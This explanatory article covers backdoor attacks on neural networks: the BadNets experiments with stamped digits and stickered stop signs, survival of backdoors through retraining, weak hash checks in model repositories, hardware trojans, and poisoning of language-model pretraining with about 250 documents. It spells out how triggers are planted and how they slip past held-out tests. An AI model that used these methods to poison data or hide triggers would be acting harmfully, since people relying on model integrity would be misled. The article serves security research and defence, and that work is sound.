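# BadNets: Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks and Hardware Threats to Model Integrity

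## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour in which the network gives an output chosen by an attacker whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise works normally. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a few pixels in the corner of an image or a phrase in a document. Research on the subject began at New York University with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that someone who trains a network for a customer can return one that reads street signs accurately but identifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a certain sticker. The paper calls such a network a BadNet. Others call it a trojaned network, which can be confusing because hardware engineers use "trojan" for a malicious circuit in a chip.

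The attack matters because few people train their own networks. Training can take weeks on many processors, so users pay a cloud company to do it or download a model that someone else has trained. Either way, they get a network defined by a very large set of numbers that they did not choose and cannot interpret.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function. An image classifier takes a list of numbers *x*, the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a list of numbers *y*, one for each possible class ("stop", "speed limit", "yield"). The numbers in *y* add up to 1 and serve as probabilities, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest one. The output for a given image depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. An image classifier can have millions of them.

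Between input and output the numbers pass through layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds a constant called a bias (which people usually count among the weights) and applies a simple function φ:

*aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)*

Here *aᵢ* is the list of numbers that layer *i* outputs, and *a₀* is the image itself. One common φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

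A backdoor can hide in a network's weights and biases, as a small example shows. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit in the first layer has a weight of 1 on each of four pixels in a corner, a weight of 0 on every other pixel and a bias of −3.5. If all four pixels are white, the sum is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and the unit passes on a positive number. If one of the four is black, the sum is −0.5, and the unit passes on zero. So the unit detects a small white square. Large weights leading from the unit to the "speed limit" output complete the backdoor. On any image without the square, the network computes exactly what it would have computed without the unit.

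Gu and colleagues first describe a similar design, in which a second, smaller network detects the trigger and a final layer then replaces the first network's answer. Their attacker cannot deliver this design because the customer fixes the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. The attacker therefore has to build the detector into the customer's network by choosing only its weights.

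### Training and the held-out test

Normally nobody sets the weights by hand. Training finds them from labelled examples, images *x₁* to *x_S* with correct labels *z₁* to *z_S*. A loss function *L* measures how far the network's output for an example lies from its label. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. It comes to about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and to about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training looks for the weights Θ that make the total loss smallest:

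*Θ\* = arg min_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)*

Finding the true minimum is intractable in general, so the software repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to lower the loss. The formula does not take into account where the labels came from. If some examples pair a white square with the label "speed limit", weights that reproduce the pairing have a lower loss than weights that do not, so training moves the weights towards those values.

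A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since a large network can memorise its training data. Users therefore hold some labelled examples back from training and measure accuracy on those. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer accepts the network only if its accuracy on the held-out examples reaches a threshold, which might come from the customer's own experience, a simpler model trained in-house or the contract with the trainer. The attacker never sees the held-out images, but doesn't need to as long as none of them contains the trigger.

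The attacker must produce a network that meets the customer's accuracy threshold but, for every input that contains the trigger, gives a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses that label, while in an untargeted attack it can be any wrong label.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output.

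In an invented example, a user runs 1,000 ordinary street-sign images through a backdoored network, which labels 960 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. A network without the backdoor might have scored 96.5%, a difference too small to raise suspicion. Someone who knows the trigger then adds the sticker to 200 images of stop signs, and the network labels 188 of them "speed limit", nine "stop" and three "yield". The attacker wanted "speed limit", so only the 188 count as successes, and the attack success rate is 188 / 200, or 94%. If the attacker had wanted any wrong label, the three labeled "yield" would count too, and the rate would be 191 / 200, or 95.5%.

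The 200 images must not include real speed-limit signs, because correct classifications of those signs would count as successful attacks. It also helps to test the same images on a network without the backdoor. If that network classifies four of them as speed-limit signs, then two percentage points of the 94% success rate are ordinary error.

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate are measured on separate sets of images, so a user who has only the clean images can measure clean accuracy precisely and still know nothing about the attack success rate. To build the set of images containing the trigger, the user would already have to know the trigger.

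### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Attackers can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the architecture and weights, can calculate how each pixel affects the loss and change the pixels to make a wrong answer more likely. Other methods need only the network's answers, typically to fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

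Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". For example, Evtimov and colleagues designed sticker patterns that cause a classifier with no backdoor to misread a stop sign. Because the classifier's weights were already fixed, they had to search for a pattern that worked. A backdoor attacker chooses the sticker first, perhaps a plain yellow Post-it note, and then trains the network to respond to it, so the trigger can be much less conspicuous.

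Universal perturbations are harder to distinguish from backdoor triggers. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when an attacker adds it to most images, and some work across networks with different architectures. In principle, testing the pattern on an honestly trained network tells the two apart, because a universal perturbation also fools that network and a backdoor trigger does not. In practice, a customer who has outsourced training rarely has such a network to compare with.

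Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat despite defences against adversarial examples, because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is part of a neural network's intended use.

Data poisoning, which is also related to backdoors, means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is only one possible aim. An older one was to make the model perform badly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters that used "spam" messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages then blocked legitimate mail. This kind of damage lowers the model's measured accuracy, so a user who monitors accuracy will normally notice it.

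Shen and colleagues, working on networks that many users train jointly, poisoned 10% of the training data and caused errors on one chosen class with a 99% success rate. Gu and colleagues point out that a held-out test would probably expose this attack, because the network performs badly on ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the answer for only a few inputs, which the attacker picks in advance. It uses no trigger, so the attacker cannot extend it to a new input later, whereas a backdoor triggered by a sticker works on any stop sign with that sticker on it.

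### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they damage. Integrity means nobody has altered a model or its outputs without authorization. Confidentiality means the weights, training data and design stay secret from unauthorized people. Availability means users can get timely, reliable service. In a hospital's records system, a falsified blood type violates integrity, a leaked diagnosis violates confidentiality, and a crashed server violates availability.

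The NIST taxonomy follows this division. Its latest final edition is from March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on AI agents and is accepting comments until 18 December. The 2025 edition classifies the main attacks as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data, and later the input | Integrity |
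| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Integrity |
| Adversarial example ("evasion") | The input | Integrity |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Training data | Availability |
| Model extraction | Nothing | Privacy |

Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction, the reconstruction of a secret model from its outputs or from physical leakage, as a privacy attack because researchers in this field use "privacy" for both stolen models and exposed training data. In older terminology, it is a breach of confidentiality. Adversarial examples count as integrity attacks, even though they leave the weights unchanged, because the definition depends on whether the system produces outputs that serve the attacker's objective. Poisoning that lowers accuracy counts as an availability attack because a model can become too inaccurate to use, as when a spam filter blocks every message.

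The headings group attacks more by the attacker's aim than by technique, so one technique can appear under several. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy. The properties also depend on one another. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has reconstructed the weights can then mount the stronger white-box attacks.

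Hardware attacks fit the taxonomy less well because Vassilev and colleagues restrict it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. They mention Rowhammer, a memory fault in which rapid repeated access to one row of DRAM (a computer's main memory) changes bits in neighbouring rows, but only as a means of inferring secrets. Xu, Arafin and Qu (2021) cover hardware attacks in *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective*. They treat deliberate memory faults and malicious circuits as threats to a network's integrity, and information leakage through timing or power consumption as a threat to its privacy.

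### From the data to the chip

Collecting data is the first stage of building a model, and it is the stage with the most possible attackers. Developers of language models gather text from many websites, so anyone who can publish on one of those sites may be able to place text in the training set. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a listed domain and replace its content. The people whom developers recruit to write or rate example answers can also tamper with the data.

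During training, an attacker who runs the computation has far more control, and can add examples, change the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights directly. Suppliers of the training software can also interfere. One attack lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training.

Many users download a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. The backdoor can then come from whoever uploaded the model or from anyone who can swap the file on its way to the user. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. The threat now extends to software that acts on its own. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's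 machine.

A stored model is a file of numbers on a disk. An employee, contractor or intruder who can write to that disk can change the numbers without access to the original training data.

To run the model, the computer copies the weights into memory. A Rowhammer attacker can flip bits there by controlling an unprivileged program on the same machine. Cosmic rays also flip bits in memory, but at random. Xu and colleagues list inserting a backdoor in memory as one goal of hardware attackers, who alter the stored weights so that the model fails on some tasks and not others. The file on disk stays intact, and any held-out test the user ran before deployment measured the model before its weights were altered.

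The last point of attack is the chip that does the multiplying and adding, often an accelerator (a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks quickly). Its designers or the factory that makes it could insert a hardware trojan, a circuit with its own trigger, such as a particular input image. When triggered, the trojan can switch the chip's output to a label the attacker chose, so the answer can be wrong even if every weight in memory is correct.

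## BadNets: the poisoned digit reader and the stop sign

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training, rather than one who can only slip data into someone else's training set. They published the work in 2017 and again in 2019, in a journal version with Kang Liu as a fourth author. Both versions contain the same experiments, but the journal version states the attacker's goals more fully and updates a survey of the websites people download models from.

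### The attacker's goals

In the outsourced-training scenario, the user sends the trainer an architecture *F* and a training set, and accepts the returned weights if the network's accuracy *A* on a held-out set *D_valid* is at least *a\**. An honest trainer would return weights Θ\*. The attacker returns other weights, Θ_adv, which have to satisfy two conditions:

*A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a\**

*argmax F_Θadv(x) = l(x) ≠ argmax F_Θ\*(x), for every x with P(x) = 1*

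Here the function *P* equals 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, "argmax" picks the class with the highest probability, and *l(x)* is the label the attacker wants for the input *x*.

The condition on triggered inputs compares the backdoored network's output with the honest network's output, not with the correct label. Taken literally, this means that if the honest network already mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the same mistake by the backdoored network doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

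In the other scenario, the user downloads a trained network and retrains part of it for a related task, a practice called transfer learning. The attacker now has three goals, listed in the journal version. The network must be accurate on the task it was advertised for, because the user may test it before retraining. After retraining, it must be accurate on the user's new task, but it must still give wrong outputs when inputs from that task contain the trigger. This is harder for the attacker, who doesn't see the user's new data and can't control the retraining.

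### Six thousand stamped digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28×28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). The task is to identify the digit in each image, from 0 to 9.

The attacker copies a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, and changes its label. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network as usual. With *p* = 0.1, the 6,000 stamped copies bring the training set to 66,000 images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust settings such as the step size to bring the training error down, which an attacker who runs the training can do.

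The originals stay in the training set with their correct labels, so each of those 6,000 digits appears twice. A 7, for example, appears once unmarked and labelled "7", and once with a mark in the corner and labelled "0". Only the mark accounts for the difference in label.

Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image. It is dark because LeCun and colleagues, who prepared the data, shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a larger frame, leaving a dark border.

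Gu and colleagues also tried two ways of relabelling the stamped images. In the single-target attack, stamped copies of one digit get the label of one other digit, and they ran all 90 combinations. In the all-to-all attack, the label of every stamped digit moves up by one, so a 3 is labelled 4 and a 9 is labelled 0.

### Why training learns the trigger and testing misses it

A simpler classifier than theirs shows the mechanism. Suppose the classifier has a single layer and computes a score for each class *k* by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results:

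*sₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ*

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the trigger is one corner pixel that is 0 on every clean image and 1 on every stamped one. On a clean image, that pixel adds its weight times zero to each score, so its weights can take any value without changing clean predictions.

Suppose the corner pixel now has a weight of 15 towards the class "0" and 0 towards every other class, and that on clean images the winning class always leads "0" by less than 12. A clean 7 might score 14 for "7" and 5 for "0", a lead of 9. Lighting the corner pixel raises the score for "0" to 20, so the classifier outputs "0". The same happens to every other stamped image, because adding 15 overcomes any lead below 12.

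A held-out test can't detect this. All 10,000 test images have a dark corner, so the classifier's accuracy is exactly the same with the weight of 15 as with a weight of 0.

Nobody has to put the 15 there by hand. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss changes when the weight changes a little. With the logarithmic loss, the slope for the weight from pixel *j* to class *k* is

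*(qₖ − 1)xⱼ* if *k* is the labelled class, and *qₖxⱼ* otherwise,

where *qₖ* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to class *k*. For the corner pixel on a clean image *xⱼ* is 0, so the slope is 0 and the image leaves the weight alone. On a stamped image with the label "0", *xⱼ* is 1. If the classifier gives "0" a probability of 0.001, the slope is −0.999, and training raises the weight to lower the loss. The push continues until the probability is close to 1. All the stamped images push this weight in the same direction, and no clean image pushes back. In an honest training run, by contrast, the weight simply stays at whatever small random value it started with.

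Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran almost this experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained logistic regression, the single-layer classifier just described, on 8,000 MNIST images and tested it on 2,000. Their trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and they stamped and relabelled the chosen images in place instead of adding copies. With 10% of the training images poisoned, clean accuracy was 89.80%, against 90.05% without poisoning, a difference of five test images. The attack success rate was 98.89%, measured only on images whose true class was not the target.

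For comparison, they gave 10% of the images random wrong labels without adding a trigger. Accuracy fell to 85.90%, with 83 fewer images classified correctly. Wrong labels on ordinary images visibly reduce accuracy because they contradict the rest of the data, a conflict that the trigger avoids by appearing only on mislabeled images.

### How general the mechanism is

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this observation into a theorem for two-class problems. They consider classifiers that combine features of the input, and suppose that some feature is always zero on clean data. If a trigger makes that feature nonzero, always with the same sign, and doesn't change the features that clean data use, then a learner that fits its training set perfectly will, with high probability, learn the backdoor and stay accurate on clean inputs.

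The number of poisoned examples the theorem requires depends on how complex the classifiers are and on the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. As the clean data grow, the poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero while the attack still works.

They call the underlying weakness memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on real data. A backdoor requires only a little of this capacity. In a linear classifier with far more input dimensions than the data use, a randomly chosen trigger usually works, even if the attacker doesn't know what the clean data look like.

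Manoj and Blum prove a limit on such attacks. Suppose a gap separates the two classes, and the learner accepts only classifiers that preserve its full width. If the trigger moves an image by no more than the width of the gap, and there are enough poisoned examples, no such classifier fits the training set. The learner would see that the loss never reaches zero and could suspect tampering. But this requires knowing in advance how wide the gap should be, and someone training a large network on photographs doesn't know that.

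Datasets of photographs also rarely have a pixel that is always black. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied clean data that vary in every direction, but more in some than in others. They proved that, for a trigger of fixed strength, the attack on a linear classifier trained with squared loss works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. The dark corner of MNIST is the extreme case, with no variation at all. They found the same pattern in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained to separate two classes of small colour photographs.

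Their more surprising result is that, if the mark used in the later attack stays the same, making the training mark brighter raises attack success only up to a point and then lowers it. The single-layer example gives a rough idea why. Training stops increasing the mark's weight once the mark adds enough to the target's score, say 15. If the attacker trains with a mark of brightness 0.5, the weight has to reach 30. With a mark of brightness 1, it only has to reach 15, so a mark of brightness 0.5 on a real object adds only 7.5, which isn't enough to flip an image with a lead of 9. A very faint training mark fails because the stamped images hardly differ from clean ones and have little effect on the network.

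### The digit results

Gu and colleagues' digit reader was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer had 16 five-by-five-pixel filters, and the second had 32 filters. Two fully connected layers then turned the results into a probability for each digit. When trained on unpoisoned data, the network misread 0.50% of clean test images.

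In the single-target attacks with the one-pixel trigger, the backdoored networks misread between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean images, depending on the pair of digits. On stamped images, Gu and colleagues counted an error whenever the network failed to give the attacker's label. The highest error rate among the 90 pairs was 0.09%, for stamped 1s that the attacker wanted read as 5s, so the attack success rate was at least 99.91% for every pair.

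The all-to-all attack is harder because the network has to read the digit correctly and then use the trigger to shift the answer. The single-layer classifier could not do this, because a lit corner pixel adds the same amounts to the ten scores whatever digit the image shows. To turn every 3 into a 4, the pixel would have to add more to the score for "4" than to the score for "3". It would also have to add more to "5" than to "4", and so on up to "9", and then more to "0" than to "9". But "0" would also have to receive less than "1", so no ten numbers can meet all the conditions.

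The backdoor required no change to the convolutional network's architecture. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of stamped images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network, a difference of two images in a test set of 10,000. A user comparing the two on clean images would have had no reason to prefer the honestly trained one.

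Gu and colleagues then plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks. In both the one-pixel and the pattern versions, they found filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger. So training had produced a detector much like the hand-made unit with four white pixels, in a network of ordinary size.

BadNets also tested training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images were stamped. More stamped images lowered the error on triggered inputs but raised it on clean ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to stamp few images, and 10% was enough for the attack to work. Khan and Abusaqer got attack success rates of at least 96% with 5% of the images stamped.

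### Stop signs

Gu and colleagues then moved from digits on a black background, an easy case, to photographs taken from cars. They used the U.S. traffic signs dataset, which has 8,612 images with each sign boxed and labeled, and grouped the signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Their network was Faster-RCNN, an object detector that proposes boxes that might contain objects and then classifies what is in each box.

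The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto training images, using the signs' bounding boxes to position and scale them. They could not match a trigger to the angle of the sign because the dataset doesn't record angles.

In one version of the attack, stop signs with the sticker got the label "speed limit". The results, in per cent, were as follows.

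| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

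Each of the three stickers made the backdoored network misclassify more than 90% of stop signs. Some of those errors would have happened without the backdoor, because a sticker covers part of the sign. A network without the backdoor correctly classifies 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so ordinary error can explain at most 18.7 percentage points of that sticker's 90.3% success rate.

Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to the baseline network's. That is fair for the yellow square and flower networks, but the bomb network's average is 2.9 points lower, and its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs is 76.3%, down from the baseline's 88.3%. A user who checked only the average might accept the bomb network, but one who checked each class and knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably become suspicious. The attacker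 can avoid this by testing several triggers and delivering the network with the smallest side effects.

In the other version of the attack, any sign with the sticker got a random wrong label. With the yellow square, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%, while the clean network scored 82.0% on the same images. Guessing at random among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the backdoored network must have recognised the signs and then avoided the right label. This attack also noticeably lowered accuracy on signs without stickers, to 86.4% from the clean network's 90.0%.

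Gu and colleagues also tried the attack outdoors. They stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it and ran the photograph through the network trained on digital yellow squares. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were around, and took the note down afterwards.)

This shows that a digitally trained trigger can work on a real object, but the test covered one sign in one place, and later work suggests that it overstates how well the attack works. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Doan and colleagues that detectors trained on pasted triggers respond poorly to physical ones, including on traffic signs. It also points out that a detector can report the same object twice, once under the attacker's label and once under the correct one. When Dunnett and colleagues attacked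 a Faster-RCNN detector of everyday objects by relabelling its training data, the detector gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of the objects with the trigger, but it still detected the true class for 44.7% of them. A car that receives both "stop" and "speed limit" for one sign might well stop. Gu and colleagues give no count of such double detections.

An attacker who runs the training can fix much of this. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever the detector gave a triggered object its true class with high confidence. The penalty cut the share of objects still detected correctly from 44.7% to 3.2%, and made the backdoors carry over better to physical triggers.

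Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters in the traffic-sign networks that specifically detected the sticker, perhaps because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. But they found three groups of neurons (the units that make up a layer) in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

### From American to Swedish signs

Those neurons matter for a user who downloads the network and retrains it. In the transfer experiment, the user wants to sort Swedish traffic signs into five classes. The user keeps the American network's convolutional layers, which turn a photograph into general features such as edges and shapes. The user then replaces the three layers after them and trains the new layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. Tutorials at the time recommended this method because it needs less data and computing time than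 training a whole network.

Retraining a downloaded model is still common. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes users whose hardware only allows them to retrain part of a network, such as its last few layers. Many get their models from platforms like Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one.

The Swedish network built on the backdoored American one classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for the one built on an honestly trained American network. With the yellow square on the signs, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the three groups of neurons still became active when the sticker was present.

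Retraining on clean data leaves the backdoor in place for much the same reason as in the digit example. If a neuron is inactive on every clean Swedish sign, the gradient of the loss is zero for each new weight leading out of it, so training leaves those weights at their random starting values. When a sticker activates the neuron, it pushes the output in an arbitrary direction that the attacker can't control. The attacker could choose "speed limit" as the American network's output, but the Swedish classes did not exist when the attacker trained that network, so the backdoor can only cause errors in general on Swedish signs.

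The backdoor itself had little effect on some classes. The backdoored network's accuracy on Swedish warning signs fell by 22.6 points when the sticker was present, but the clean network's fell by 17.3 points on the same signs, so most of the drop came from the sticker hiding part of the sign.

To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor *k* before the user downloaded the network, which made those neurons respond more strongly to the sticker. These are the results on Swedish signs, in per cent.

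| Network | Clean signs | Signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored, *k* = 1 (unchanged) | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| *k* = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| *k* = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| *k* = 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 |
| *k* = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| *k* = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

Clean accuracy falls as *k* grows, so the trigger neurons must respond at least slightly to clean Swedish signs. Multiplying their input amplifies this response too.

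The paper's best-known figure for this attack is the 25% drop in accuracy given in the abstract of both versions, and readers can easily apply it to the wrong network. Without strengthening, the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs is 8.6 points below the honest network's and 13.3 points below its own accuracy on clean signs. The drop reaches 25 points only at *k* = 20, where accuracy on stickered signs is 45.1%, compared with the honest network's 70.2%. The journal version adds to the confusion because its introduction gives the 25% figure first and then describes strengthening as increasing the effect further.

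That stronger attack also reduces accuracy on clean images by more than the 3% stated in the text of both versions. In their reported results, clean accuracy at *k* = 20 is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 points below the unstrengthened one. The drop is 3 points only in comparison with *k* = 10, which is already a strengthened network. A user with no honest Swedish network to compare with might still accept 68.3% accuracy, but the strengthened attack is easier to notice than a 3% drop would suggest.

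The user in this experiment did not retrain the convolutional layers, which helped the attacker, because retraining every layer can weaken or erase a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) mention a later attack that was also designed for users who keep some layers fixed. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer.

Their own attack survives full retraining. The attacker first trains several imitations of the network the user is likely to end up with, and searches for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then teaches the network the backdoor and the user's probable task together, using similar data, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger, so that someone testing the published network with the correct trigger would see nothing unusual. When the user retrains the network on clean data, the backdoor returns with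 success rates of up to 97%.

For this to work, the attacker has to guess the user's task fairly well, but their data can come from different sources. In one test, the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs and the user retrained on another. With the trigger added, the retrained model labeled 87% of the images from other classes "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier targeted attack.

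### Getting the network to the user

In a transfer attack, the attacker also needs a way to get the network onto the user's computer. In 2017 the most popular place to find trained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page for users of Caffe, a deep learning program. It listed 39 models, mostly for image recognition. Each entry typically linked to a short page with a description, a download address for the weights and a SHA1 hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. If a user computes the downloaded file's hash and gets a different result, the file is not the one the publisher described.

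Gu and colleagues identified several ways an attacker could get a backdoored model to users. The attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or point an existing entry at one, and supply a matching hash. They could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file on its way to the user if the connection was unencrypted. In those last two cases the hash would no longer match, but only a user who checked it would find out.

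Few users seemed to check the hashes. Twenty-two of the models had no listed hash. For another, a popular network called Network in Network, the listed hash did not match the file. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

By the time of the journal version, the Caffe Model Zoo had 44 models, and 20 of the 27 description pages had no hash. The Network in Network model had gained 14 stars and one comment, but its hash was still wrong. Caffe provided a script that downloaded models and checked their hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people probably downloaded the files by hand.

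The journal version also examined Keras, another popular deep learning program, which downloads weights automatically and stored a hash for each model. Because of a bug in its download function, Keras never checked the downloaded files against these hashes. Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug. According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.get_file* documentation, the function now verifies a file if the caller supplies an optional hash.

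A matching hash would not have exposed the Swedish user's network, because the attacker trained it and could publish a correct hash for it. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that users get models from sources they trust, over connections that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require trainers to sign their models digitally. The journal version cites The Update Framework, an existing system for distributing ordinary software securely, as an example to follow.

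For networks from untrusted sources, BadNets called for ways to find a backdoor in the weights themselves. It predicted that this would be difficult, since nobody can fully explain what a trained network does. The 2017 version suggested examining parts of the network that never become active during validation. The neurons that responded to the sticker in the traffic-sign network would have looked inactive to a user with only clean images.

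## Poisoned documents in language model training

The attacker in BadNets ran the training. An outsider who can only insert examples into someone else's data has far less control. They can't adjust the step size if the training error stays high, try several triggers and keep the best one, or know how much clean data the training set will contain.

Chen and colleagues studied this weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) and planted a backdoor with only a few poisoned images. But anyone who looks through such data may notice a mislabelled image, such as a 7 labelled "0". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks correct.

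The single-layer digit reader shows why this is harder. The slope for the corner pixel's weight is −0.999 for a stamped 7 labelled "0", but only −0.01 for a clearly written 0, because the classifier already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Training on the clear 0 therefore barely moves the weight. The attacker has to make the image harder to recognise, for instance by distorting it slightly, so that the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label.

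Labels pose no separate problem for an attacker who poisons text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so the label at each position is the next token in the document, and an attacker who writes the document also writes the labels. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers use far more text from across the public web than anyone could read.

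Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two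 smallest models on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document from the Pile, a public text collection, followed by the trigger, a fixed string, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoored model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained.

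Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))*

where *p* is the probability that a model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high.

They had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. By their reading of the outputs, an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. (These are averages over the prompts, so they don't give the share of prompts that produced gibberish.)

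A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the largest training set that is

*420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

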